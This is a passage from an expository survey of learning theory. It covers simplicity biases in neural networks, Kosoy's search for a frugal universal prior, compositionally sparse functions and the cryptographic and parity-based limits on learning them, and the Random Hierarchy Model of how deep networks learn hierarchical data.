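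To measure simplicity, they wrote each function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and calculated the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity. This is roughly the number of new patterns a compression program finds as it reads the string. A function that always answers "no" gives a string of 128 zeros, which has very low complexity.

Chris Mingard and colleagues extended the work on random, untrained networks to trained ones in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025). They used how often each function appears in random networks as a prior, and combined it with how well the function fits the training data. This accurately predicted which functions networks learned through ordinary training. They also weakened the preference for simplicity by starting from larger random weights, which make a network's output change erratically with its input.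 These networks could still fit the training data, but they did worse on new inputs when the target function was simple.

The preference for simple functions has to be strong to be useful. The number of possible strings doubles with every extra bit of complexity, so if each simple function were only slightly more likely than each complex one, the complex ones would still have most of the total probability. Mingard and colleagues found that the networks' preference is strong enough to offset this growth.

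The Lempel–Ziv measure only roughly approximates program length, and it requires a list of the function's answers to every input. Such a list is impossible for realistic networks, since even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible versions. Networks also do not favour every function with a short program. Parity, which accepts an input if it has an even number of ones, takes a line or two of code. But Giacomo De Palma and colleagues proved in 2019 that a random network typically keeps its answer until many bits of the input have changed, whereas parity switches its answer whenever a single bit changes. Random weights are therefore very unlikely to produce parity. People also find parity, the rule behind Shepard's type VI, hard to learn, so in this case the bias of networks is closer to the human one than program length is.

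Newer results concern the size of a network's weights, which many training methods are designed to keep small. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that choosing the smallest weights that fit the data amounts to a strong preference for short programs. It also discusses a 2025 proof by Arthur Jacot that relates the size of the weights to the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes the same function. Both results are about the smallest weights that suffice, but training may settle on larger ones, so we can't tell from the theorems alone which function a given network will learn.

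### A frugal universal prior

Kosoy is looking for a "frugal universal prior", one that keeps the advantages of Solomonoff's prior and also allows efficient algorithms. Deep learning may already use such a prior. Kosoy told Petillo that neural networks succeed with text, sound and images, although there are theorems that no algorithm can learn efficiently from arbitrary data. The world must therefore have general properties that make it learnable, but nobody has described them mathematically. Kosoy guesses that they involve compositionality, meaning that we can often describe things as made of parts that we can treat largely separately.

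The aim is a theory of agents, which act as well as predict, so the prior is over environments. Kosoy asks that it have four properties:

- It gives more probability to environments with shorter descriptions.
- It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each environment, an agent can find a nearly optimal way to act in a feasible amount of time, meaning polynomial in the length of its history and of the environment's description.
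- An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can learn to act well in a feasible amount of time, with a good regret bound.

An agent's regret is how much less reward it collects than it would have if it had known the environment and acted optimally from the start. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. No agent can guarantee this if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward forever and the other to nothing forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Whichever it picks, its regret grows without limit in one of the two possible environments. Kosoy calls such irreversible outcomes traps and asks for a regret bound only in environments without them.

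Even without traps, a short description doesn't guarantee fast learning. In Kosoy's example, an agent types a password one bit at a time. It reaches a rewarding state if the password is right and starts again if it is wrong. With a 30-bit password, the environment's description is only slightly longer than 30 bits, and an agent that knows the password needs 30 steps. An agent that doesn't know it must try about half a billion passwords on average. Each wrong password rules out only one possibility in a billion, whereas each mistake by a learner that predicts a sequence halves the remaining probability. A realistic regret bound must therefore make an exception for unstructured information that the agent can only guess.

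Kosoy has also conjectured that, with such an exception, a time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior might be feasible after all. A pseudorandom generator's output is hard to predict because it depends on a secret starting value, which is structureless information much like a password. But the evidence for the conjecture is weak, since the known results hold only on average over problems.

The existing alternatives have opposite problems. A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Algorithms can learn an unknown MDP efficiently if it has few states and no traps. But the time and data they need grow with the number of states, and a room with 20 objects, each of which can be in 10 conditions, has 10^20 states. These algorithms also usually have no preference for simple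 environments, so a highly regular room is as hard to learn as a chaotic one. Solomonoff's prior includes every computable environment and favors simple ones. However, an agent has to work out the consequences of its actions in order to plan, and under this prior that may be impossible in any reasonable time, even for a single environment.

### Languages built from small parts

A natural way to deal with the number of states is to describe an environment through its parts. If each object in the room has its own table of 10 conditions and the objects don't affect one another, the description takes only about 200 entries. Time limits on ordinary programs don't capture this kind of structure, which Kosoy suspects is why they work badly. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists three candidate languages that do build it in.

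Compositional polytope-MDPs combine smaller environments in two ways. One runs parts side by side and independently, each at its own pace. The other nests faster processes inside slower ones, as cooking a meal includes chopping an onion, which includes individual knife movements. An agent can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, so planning is feasible. In 2023, Kosoy still listed regret bounds for this language and more ways to combine parts as future work. With only the two existing ways, it is hard to describe a world in which objects collide or people talk to each other.

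String machines combine automata instead. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and a transducer is an automaton that also produces output. String machines are named after string diagrams, in which boxes stand for operations and lines carry the output of one operation to the next.

Kosoy illustrates the savings with a machine that checks whether a sequence repeats with period n. For n = 3, the sequence 011011 passes, because it consists of 011 twice, and 011010 fails. The machine is a chain of n small transducers, each responsible for one position in the cycle:

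1. The first transducer looks at symbols 1, 4, 7 and so on. It passes the whole sequence on unchanged if these symbols are all equal, and otherwise sends an error signal.
2. The next one does the same for symbols 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the last one for symbols 3, 6, 9 and so on. A transducer that receives an error signal passes it on.
3. The sequence has period 3 if it comes out at the end of the chain. In the case of 011010, the last transducer finds a 1 in third place and a 0 in sixth place, and reports an error.

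Each transducer needs to store only its position in the cycle and the symbol, if any, that it has read at its own position. For n = 20 and two symbols, that takes at most 61 states, including one for errors, so the chain has at most 1,220 states. A single automaton without parts would have to store all of the first 20 symbols, because it must check the rest of the sequence against them. Each possible beginning needs its own state, so the automaton needs at least 2^20 states, over a million. In general, the chain's description grows polynomially with n, while the single automaton's table grows exponentially.

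Such chains cannot do some simple tasks, like checking whether two sequences are equal. Kosoy's solution is a special box that receives a diagram from another part of the machine and runs it. One level of this is enough to compare two sequences. With unlimited levels, a string machine can simulate any computer program, which brings back the problem of programs that never stop. The language therefore needs restrictions, but it is not yet clear which ones would keep it both rich and tractable.

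A compact description is also not enough to make a machine learnable. Some algorithms identify an unknown automaton by testing it on chosen inputs and requesting counterexamples to their hypotheses. The number of queries they need is polynomial in the number of states, and the period-20 checker has a million states in its full table. Kosoy would like an algorithm whose number of queries grows with the length of the description instead.

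Infra-Bayesian logic is the least developed of the three candidates. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of agents that have only a partial description of the world and so can't assign a precise probability to everything. A predicate such as "is red" corresponds to a set of things in ordinary logic, but in infra-Bayesian logic it corresponds to a generalised probability distribution that can leave some probabilities open. The full version is not yet completely defined because of technical difficulties. A simpler version is, but it is less suited to describing environments. There are hints that the most basic version might be easier to compute with than ordinary logic.

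### Learning with partial models

A learner can learn something made of parts by adding one part at a time, but its model is incomplete until it has them all. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies how such a learner could make predictions. In standard online learning, the learner predicts one label at a time, sees the correct answer after each prediction, and is judged by how many mistakes it makes. In the ambiguous version, the learner can predict several labels at once, and the hypotheses can also allow several.

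A learner can't avoid mistakes by always naming every label. Suppose the true hypothesis allows rain or snow on cold days, and it snows on a cold day. The prediction "rain or snow" is correct, but "rain, snow or sun" is a mistake because the true hypothesis excludes sun.

The main result is that the number of mistakes the best learner makes over N rounds behaves in one of three ways, depending on the hypothesis class. It is bounded by a constant, grows roughly like the square root of N, or is at least proportional to N. A similar division exists for "apple tasting", where the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it, and *Ambiguous Online Learning* shows how to translate one problem into the other.

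These bounds apply to mistakes, not running time. Kosoy found that the quantity that determines the bound behaves well under some ways of splitting a hypothesis class into parts. But by the time the paper came out, attempts to turn this into efficient algorithms had produced little, and Kosoy was more hopeful about other approaches.

### Efficient predictors for repetitive sequences

Those other approaches have since produced efficient algorithms for a simpler problem, predicting sequences with no randomness. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) wants a predictor that runs fast, has a proven limit on its mistakes, and becomes nearly perfect on a rich variety of sequences. Solomonoff's method fails only on speed. Deep learning is fast and seems to handle a rich variety of sequences, but nobody has proved strong limits on its mistakes.

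Kosoy's main algorithm uses LZ77, a compression method from the 1970s. LZ77 cuts a sequence into pieces, each of which is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something that has occurred before. The number of pieces, m, serves as the measure of complexity. The algorithm predicts as follows:

1. It takes the piece it is currently reading and finds all the earlier places where the same symbols occurred.
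2. Each of these places votes for the symbol that came next there, and the algorithm predicts the winner.
3. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of the places voted for a wrong symbol and drop out. There were fewer than n places to begin with, where n is the length of the sequence, so this can happen at most log₂ n times within a piece.
4. It may also be wrong about the first symbol of each piece. In total, it makes at most m(1 + log₂ n) mistakes.

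The Fibonacci word is a sequence that never settles into a cycle. Its first two stages are 0 and 01, and each later stage is the previous stage followed by the one before it, which gives 010, 01001 and 01001010. LZ77 cuts the word's first million symbols into about 30 pieces, so the algorithm makes at most about 630 mistakes on them. The algorithm also saves memory and time by storing the pieces instead of the full history.

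The number of pieces is closely related to the length of the shortest set of rules that builds the sequence by joining smaller blocks into larger ones. Kosoy chose this measure because many things in the world have a hierarchical structure. Kosoy also proves that a complexity measure allows a predictor with few mistakes exactly when the number of sequences with complexity up to m is no more than roughly 2^m, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. As with the weighted bound at the start of this section, preferring low-complexity hypotheses helps a learner only if there aren't too many of them.

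Simplicity in this sense can differ from simplicity for people. The Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001, has a 1 at each position whose number, counting from zero, contains an odd number of ones in binary. An automaton with just two states can compute any symbol from the binary digits of its position, so the sequence is about as simple as one can be by that measure, even though its rule is again parity.

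Another drawback of counting the states of such an automaton is that the count depends on the base in which positions are written, such as binary or decimal. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) proposes a measure that does not depend on the base. It describes a sequence by a set of equations, each of which either fixes one symbol or states that two evenly spaced selections of symbols are equal. This covers many more kinds of pattern, and a polynomial-time predictor can learn them with a number of mistakes at most proportional to m log n, where m is now the number of equations. But Kosoy found no useful limit on the memory the predictor needs.

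*Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) restores the limit by allowing fewer patterns. Its descriptions build a sequence by interleaving shorter ones, taking a symbol from each in turn, and only certain numbers of sequences can be interleaved at once. Mistakes and memory both grow nearly in proportion to the complexity, though memory also grows exponentially with how many such numbers the language allows. Whether a richer language must always make prediction less efficient in this way is an open question.

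All three papers assume that the sequence follows its rule without exception. If even one symbol in ten were random, the shortest description would grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, and the limit on mistakes would become useless. The predictors also don't take actions, so the results don't yet address planning, traps or regret. Kosoy sees no obstacle in principle to extending the results to random processes and to agents that act, and has some leads for doing so.

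## Compositional functions: few examples, hard computation

Kosoy guessed that compositionality helps make the world learnable. This idea has a precise version for concepts that are functions on inputs. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if we can build it from parts that each take at most a small number of inputs, where this limit stays fixed as d grows and the number of parts grows at most polynomially with d. A part can take original inputs or the outputs of other parts. For example, a function of 64 inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the 32 results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. This function has 63 parts with two inputs each.

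Compositional structure greatly reduces the number of examples a learner needs. But the examples don't show the function's parts, and finding those parts can take an infeasible amount of computation.

### How structure saves examples

In *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, Schmidt-Hieber (2017) calculated how fast a learner's error can shrink as examples accumulate. Each example consists of d numbers between 0 and 1 and the function's value at those numbers plus random noise. The error is the average squared difference between the learner's predictions and the true values on new inputs. How fast it can shrink depends on the function's smoothness β, roughly the number of times we can differentiate the function before it becomes badly behaved.

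If smoothness is all we know about the function, even the best learner's error shrinks only as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of examples, β is the smoothness and d is the number of inputs. With 64 inputs and smoothness 2, the exponent is −4/68, or −1/17. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes 100^17 = 10^34 examples.

For a compositional function, the number of inputs to each part replaces d in the exponent, and the part that is slowest to learn sets the rate. If every part takes two inputs and has smoothness 2, the exponent is −4/6, and an error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 examples. A single part with ten inputs would raise that to ten million. Rough parts also require more examples, because smoothness values below 1 multiply when one part feeds into another. The square root has smoothness 1/2 near zero, so a square root of a square root has smoothness 1/4 and takes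 a million examples to learn, compared with 10,000 for a single square root.

Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no learner can achieve a better rate for such functions in general. The figure of 1,000 illustrates how the requirement grows but doesn't predict its actual size, because it leaves out constants that depend on the number of inputs and parts.

A learner benefits from the structure only if it has a suitable bias. Wavelet methods predict by adding up functions from a fixed list. Suppose the target adds up all 64 inputs and then applies a one-input function with smoothness 1 to the sum. A suitable neural network needs about 1,000 examples for an error of 0.01, again ignoring constants, while a wavelet method needs at least 10^66.

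Schmidt-Hieber's theorem covers networks in which most weights are zero, but modern networks often have far more active weights than training examples. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to these networks by limiting the size of the weights instead of their number. Again, the number of inputs to each part matters much more than the total number of inputs. For the tree of 63 parts, the formula gives 10^52 examples at an error of 0.01, compared with 10^549 for an arbitrary function of 64 inputs. But the guarantee is much weaker than Schmidt-Hieber's. These figures are upper bounds, and nobody knows how close they are to the number of examples such networks need.

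Both theorems also assume that training finds a network that fits the data nearly as well as possible. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, tested how much of this reduction in examples ordinary training achieves. They built target functions from small parts, usually with eight inputs overall and two per part, and trained networks only on the functions' inputs and outputs. Networks whose connections matched the target's needed considerably fewer examples than dense networks, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

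Zhou and colleagues then designed networks that learn which neurons to connect. Each neuron has a position in a three-dimensional space, and neurons in neighbouring layers connect only if they are close enough. Training adjusts the positions along with the weights. The researchers compared methods by plotting error against the number of examples and measuring the area under the curve. Across 32 randomly generated targets, this area was on average 27% smaller for their networks than for dense ones. On one family of tree-shaped targets, the method closed about half of the gap between dense networks and networks given the right connections from the start. Dense networks did better when the target was a single function of many inputs, with no smaller parts.

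### A property shared by almost everything

Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, showed that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, based their proof on circuits. For functions with yes/no inputs, the idea is as follows:

1. An efficient program finishes after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of inputs.
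2. Each step changes only a small piece of the computer's memory, so a few simple gates, such as "and", "or" and "not", can do the same work. Joining the gates for all the steps gives a circuit of polynomial size.
3. Each gate takes at most two inputs, so the gates are the parts we need.

Conversely, anyone who has the parts can compute the function by working through them in order. For functions of real numbers, Poggio and Fraser also require that a small change in the input never cause a disproportionately large change in the output.

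This makes compositional sparsity a safe assumption about the world, but too broad to single out human concepts. Parity on 64 bits is compositionally sparse, because it can be computed with 63 parts that each test whether two bits differ, yet people find it hard to learn. "Grue" is also compositionally sparse, since it needs only a few more parts than "green" to compare the date with t. Even encryption functions are compositionally sparse. Preferring functions with fewer parts would favour "green" over "grue", but the number of parts depends on which basic parts we allow, just as the length of a formula depends on its connectives.

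A function can also be broken into parts in many ways, as Poggio stresses in his course slides *Sparse Compositionality* (Poggio, 2025). To compute the parity of four bits, one learner might first check whether bits 1 and 2 differ and whether bits 3 and 4 differ. Another might first compare bit 1 with bit 3 and bit 2 with bit 4. No example can distinguish the two learners, but they use different intermediate values and, in that sense, different concepts.

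*A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) goes further and argues that compositional sparsity characterises the functions that a computer can learn from data, as well as those it can compute. One reason it gives is that a network for such a function needs only a manageable number of weights, which keeps training tractable. However, a network with a manageable number of weights can still be infeasible to find, and cryptography provides the clearest examples.

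### Functions that look random

The functions of 100 bits that a circuit of 1,000 two-input gates can compute form a finite list. Each gate applies one of 16 possible operations to two signals chosen from at most 1,100, so there are at most (16 × 1,100²)^1,000 circuits. The bound for a finite list of hypotheses then gives about 336,000 examples at ε = δ = 0.05. That is a small dataset and a tiny fraction of the 2^100 possible inputs, but finding a circuit that fits it is hard.

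A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. From any one-way function, cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn such a generator into a pseudorandom function:

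1. Choose a secret key of, say, 128 random bits.
2. Use the generator to stretch the key to 256 bits, and cut the result into two new keys.
3. If the first bit of the input is 0, keep the left key. If it is 1, keep the right key.
4. Stretch and cut the chosen key in the same way for each remaining input bit. The first bit of the last key is the function's output.

Computing the output for a 100-bit input takes only 100 uses of the generator if you have the secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from one that returns a random bit for each new input, even if the algorithm can choose the inputs. The function is compositionally sparse and even hierarchical, since each input bit selects a branch of a tree.

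Suppose an efficient learner could learn every such function from random examples with an error of 10%. We could then use it to break the cryptography. We would give it examples from an unknown source, either the pseudorandom function or coin flips, and test its hypothesis on new inputs. The hypothesis would be right about 90% of the time if the source were the function, but only about half the time if it were coin flips, since earlier flips contain no information about later ones. We could therefore identify the source from how accurate the hypothesis is. Since we assumed that no efficient algorithm can do this, no such learner exists.

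With 2^128 possible keys, about 1,830 examples are enough data at ε = δ = 0.05, but an exhaustive search would have to try the keys one by one. Danhofer and colleagues point out that this kind of hardness applies whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. For the rules that join three conjunctions with "or", by contrast, the learner could avoid the difficulty by writing its answer as a list of requirements.

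The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because if every problem in NP had a fast algorithm, any function that is easy to compute would also be easy to reverse.

Everyday concepts are unlikely to resemble encryption. Danhofer and colleagues note that many narrower classes of compositional functions are efficiently learnable, and they take the success of deep networks as evidence that real problems usually have this kind of structure. However, there is no general test for whether a class has enough of it. VC dimension characterises how many examples a class needs, but *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* notes that no similar characterisation is known for efficient computation.

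### Parity with and without noise

Parity is a much simpler case in which a learner can have enough data but no feasible way to use it. Suppose that 10 of 100 bits are relevant and the label is 1 if an odd number of those 10 are ones. The learner has to find the relevant bits among about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of 10. The natural logarithm of that number is about 30, so the usual bound gives about 670 examples at ε = δ = 0.05.

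If the labels are all correct, finding the relevant bits is easy. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 otherwise. Each example gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, the input 110 with label 1 means s₁ + s₂ = 1, the input 011 with label 0 means s₂ + s₃ = 0, and the input 100 with label 0 means s₁ = 0. Solving these gives s₂ = s₃ = 1, so the second and third bits are relevant. For 100 bits, slightly more than 100 random examples usually determine the answer, and solving the equations takes about a million steps.

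This method fails if even a few labels are wrong. To isolate one unknown among 100, the learner typically has to add about 50 equations, and errors accumulate in the sum. If each label is wrong 10% of the time, the sum of 50 labels is right only 50.0007% of the time, which is almost no better than guessing.

Even with noisy labels, the correct set of bits predicts about 90% of them, while any other set predicts about half when the inputs are uniformly random. About 420 examples are then enough to identify the correct set with 95% confidence. The earlier bound of 670 is higher because it has to hold for every distribution of inputs. But the obvious way to find the set is to check all 17 trillion candidates. Faster methods exist, but in the general version of the problem, where any number of bits can be relevant, even the algorithm that Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in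 2000 takes nearly exponential time. Cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the assumption that no efficient algorithm exists for this general problem.

Parity is provably hard for one large family of learners, without any such assumption. In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, the learner asks for averages over examples, such as how often bit 7 equals the label, instead of seeing individual examples. It receives answers that are accurate to within a tolerance τ. Many standard methods work this way. Each training step of a neural network uses an average over examples, so gradient descent with large batches and limited precision faces much the same limit.

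The proof for uniformly random inputs relies on the fact that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs:

1. Code the two labels as 1 and −1. A query can then reveal something about the target only if the quantity it averages is correlated with the target.
2. Since different parities are uncorrelated with each other, one quantity can't be strongly correlated with many of them. If its values lie between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1.
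3. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above τ. For every other parity, the answer "no correlation" is within the tolerance.
4. At τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of the 1.7 × 10^13 candidates, so in the worst case the learner needs more than a billion queries.

More precise answers would reduce the number of queries, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. Either way, the learner's work is roughly proportional to the number of candidates.

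*Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, which formalises results of this kind, uses parities to show that a class can have a finite VC dimension and still be hard to learn from statistical queries. For parities on 100 bits, the VC dimension is only 100. A learner that solves equations avoids this difficulty because it uses the exact label of each example, which is also why it can't tolerate noise. Gradient descent does better on functions where partial progress improves prediction, such as hierarchies whose lower levels help to predict the label. With a parity of ten bits, a learner that has found nine of them still predicts no better than chance.

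### What changed in October 2026

Some hardness results rest on a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes/no variables can be set to meet every requirement in a list, where each requirement is met if at least one of three conditions holds. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI refuted ETH with an algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), slightly more slowly than n. This also disproves the strong version of the hypothesis, SETH, which implies ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation.

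The new algorithms don't run in polynomial time, so P ≠ NP and the existence of one-way functions remain as plausible as before. They also don't make any practical learning problem easier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

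But proofs that assumed ETH no longer support their conclusions. For example, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) derives a lower bound of n^(Ω(log n)) steps, more than any polynomial, for learning small formulas that use "and" and "or" but never "not", when the learner must output a monotone circuit of limited size. The proof assumes that even randomised algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT, which is now known to be false. These formulas may still be hard to learn, but this proof is no longer evidence that they are.

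*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which an efficient learner needs more examples than a learner with unlimited computing time. One of its results assumes that NP requires exponential time. That assumption is false if it means that 3-SAT takes 2^(cn) steps, but a weaker version, in which the exponent is a smaller power of n such as n^0.9, is compatible with the new algorithms.

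The presumed hardness of three much-studied learning problems rests on other assumptions. The problems are noisy parity, learning juntas (arbitrary functions of a few relevant bits among many), and learning DNF formulas (any number of conjunctions joined with "or"). Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2016 that DNF formulas are hard to learn, even when the learner may output a hypothesis of any form, if no polynomial-time algorithm can recognise that typical random formulas with many requirements have no solution. A 3-SAT algorithm that is only slightly faster than exponential does not by itself give an efficient learner for any of the three.

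| Hard learning task | What the hardness rests on | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Three conjunctions joined by "or", with the answer in the same form | Some problem in NP has no fast randomised algorithm | None |
| Pseudorandom functions, with the answer in any form | One-way functions exist | None |
| Parity from statistical queries | No unproved assumption | None |
| Noisy parity and juntas from random examples | Conjectures about these problems themselves | Doesn't decide them |
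| DNF formulas, with the answer in any form | Random formulas are hard to refute in polynomial time | Doesn't decide it |
| Small monotone formulas, with the answer as a monotone circuit | Randomised ETH | The assumption is false |
| Learning efficiently without extra examples (Blanc and colleagues) | NP requires exponential time | Depends on the exact meaning |

### Learning by asking

All of these results except the one for pseudorandom functions concern learners that can't choose their examples. A child, though, can point at something and ask whether it is a dog. Learning theorists call this a membership query, and it makes noisy parity easy to learn. To find out whether bit 7 is relevant, the learner picks a random input, asks for its label, flips bit 7 and asks again. Flipping a relevant bit always changes the true label, so with 10% noise the two answers differ 82% of the time for a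 relevant bit and 18% of the time for an irrelevant one. Forty such pairs for each of the 100 bits, or 8,000 queries in total, are enough to identify all the relevant bits with more than 99.9% probability.

Queries also help with automata, such as the ones that make up Kosoy's string machines. Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that learning automata efficiently from random examples alone would break widely used cryptography. Two years earlier, Dana Angluin had published an algorithm that learns them by asking whether the automaton accepts particular words and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The rule "a word must have an even number of s-sounds" shows how it works. Suppose for simplicity that the only sounds are s and t:

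1. The learner asks about the empty word, which the rule accepts, and about "s", which it rejects. The automaton must therefore be in different states after these two beginnings.
2. The learner extends each beginning by one sound. The rule accepts "t" and "ss", like the empty word, and rejects "st", like "s". So far there is no sign of a third state.
3. The learner proposes an automaton with two states, in which s switches the state and t leaves it unchanged. The teacher confirms that this is correct.
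4. For a more complicated rule, the teacher might reply with a word that the proposal gets wrong. From that word, the learner can find an ending that separates two beginnings it had treated as equivalent, and so discover a new state.

Each wrong proposal leads to at least one new state, so learning an automaton with k states takes at most k proposals. If a small error is acceptable, the learner can also test its proposal on random examples instead of asking the teacher to confirm it.

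Queries don't help with pseudorandom functions, because these are secure even against someone who can choose the inputs. Queries also require someone who can answer questions about unusual inputs. A parity learner asks about random strings, but a person may have no clear answer when asked whether a random arrangement of pixels is a dog.

### Seeing the intermediate steps

A teacher can also show the learner how to reach the answer. In the parity problem with 10 relevant bits, suppose each example includes the parities of the first relevant bit, the first two, and so on up to all ten, the last of which is the label. Each parity after the first differs from the one before exactly when the next relevant bit is 1, so the learner can find the relevant bits one at a time by checking which of the 100 bits matches each change.

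That makes 10 searches among 100 candidates, or 1,000 checks instead of 17 trillion. On random inputs without noise, each example has a one in two chance of ruling out a wrong candidate, so after 15 examples the probability that any wrong candidate remains is about 3%. Statistical queries are now also enough, because each relevant bit correlates strongly with a change in the total. The final function is the same, but the learner no longer has to find all ten bits at once.

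Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved a general version of this in 2022. They showed that a network can learn certain otherwise infeasible tasks, such as parity, by gradient descent if its training data include the results of simple intermediate steps, each of which depends on only a few earlier results. Eran Malach (2023) extended the idea to all efficiently computable functions. As Danhofer and colleagues describe the result, every such function has a dataset from which even a simple linear model can learn it by predicting the next symbol.

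In a compositionally sparse function, such as a circuit of 1,000 gates with 100 inputs, each gate has fewer than ten million possible combinations of inputs and operation. If the examples show the output of every gate, a computer can search for each gate separately, testing fewer than ten billion candidates in total. Without those outputs, it has to find all the gates together. The same applies to pseudorandom functions, whose intermediate values include the secret keys.

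Nirmit Joshi and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training data for models that produce an answer by repeatedly applying the same rule. They showed that, because the rule stays the same, the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow with the number of steps. They also described a class of rules that can express any efficient computation, and showed that a learner can efficiently find a rule in this class if it sees the steps.

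But someone has to supply those steps, and they must already know a way to break the problem into parts. Much of the inductive bias is then in the data. People do write down many intermediate results, for example in textbooks and proofs, and Poggio argues that predicting the next word exposes a model to the small dependencies it needs to learn. This is plausible for reasoning that people habitually put into words, but less so for recognising a face, where we can't report most of the steps.

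The choice of steps also affects which concepts the learner acquires. If a teacher computing the parity of four bits always reports whether bits 1 and 2 differ, students will learn that intermediate concept, although comparing bits 1 and 3 would have worked equally well. Two learners trained on the same worked solutions may therefore share concepts because they had the same teacher, even if the task doesn't favour those concepts.

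## Hierarchies that layered networks learn step by step

Finding a function's parts from examples can be infeasible unless a teacher supplies the intermediate results. But sometimes the final labels provide enough information. If pictures with wheels are more likely to show cars, a network trained only on the label "car" can still learn to detect wheels. Researchers have worked out how much data this takes by inventing hierarchies in which they control every level.

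### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a method for generating labelled strings. It starts with a label and rewrites it as a sequence of s symbols, then rewrites each of those as s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The learner has to work out the label from only the final string of s^L symbols. The rewriting rules are chosen at random once and then kept fixed. They give each symbol m alternative rewritings, and the generator picks one at random every time. Different symbols never share a rewriting, so a group of s symbols has only one possible parent.

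Alternative rewritings of the same symbol are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label. Here is a tiny hierarchy with two levels, in which every symbol has two rewritings of two symbols each:

| Symbol | Rewritings |
|---|---|
| yes | AB or CA |
| no | BC or CB |
| A | 12 or 31 |
| B | 11 or 23 |
| C | 32 or 13 |

To produce a "yes" example, the generator might choose CA, then rewrite C as 13 and A as 12, which gives the string 1312. There are 16 possible strings, eight for each label. A learner that sees only strings and labels can discover the synonyms by counting:

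1. Strings that begin with 12 or 31 always have the label "yes".
2. Strings that begin with 11 or 23 always have the label "no".
3. Strings that begin with 32 or 13 have the label "yes" half the time.
4. The learner therefore sorts the six pairs into three groups and replaces each pair with the name of its group. Only four different strings remain, AB, CA, BC and CB, and each has a single label.

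The rule that connects strings to labels is a function on inputs, while A, B and C are latent variables. The learner has recovered these variables without observing them, though its names for them may differ.

### How many examples the counting takes

In a deeper hierarchy, a pair of visible symbols is weaker evidence about the label, because each level between them adds random choices. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate how many examples are needed by comparing the strength of this evidence with the sampling noise. Let v be the number of symbols at each level and c the number of labels.

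1. Getting from a label down to a given position in the string takes L choices among m rewritings, so there are m^L possible sequences of choices. They lead to mv different groups of visible symbols, which makes about m^L/(mv) sequences per group.
2. Since the rules are random, this count varies from label to label. The relative variation is about one divided by the square root of the count, or √(mv/m^L). This is the signal.
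3. In a sample of P examples, about P/(cmv) have a given label and a given group in a given position. The relative sampling error is therefore about √(cmv/P).
4. The error drops below the signal once P exceeds c × m^L.

Suppose m = 4, s = 2 and L = 5, so the strings have 32 symbols. Ignoring constants such as the number of labels, a deep network needs m^L = 1,024 examples. A shallow network, which can't build up the hierarchy level by level, needs m^(s^L) = 4^32, or about 1.8 × 10^19. If there are four labels and four possible symbols at each level, 4^32 is also the number of possible strings, so the shallow network would have to train on a substantial share of them.

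The experiments matched both estimates. On hierarchies with two levels, two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings just to reduce their error to 70% of the error from random guessing. Deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to each group of neighbouring symbols, reached 10% of the random-guessing error after about c × m^L examples. This held for hierarchies with different numbers of levels, labels and synonyms, and deep networks without such filters gave similar results.

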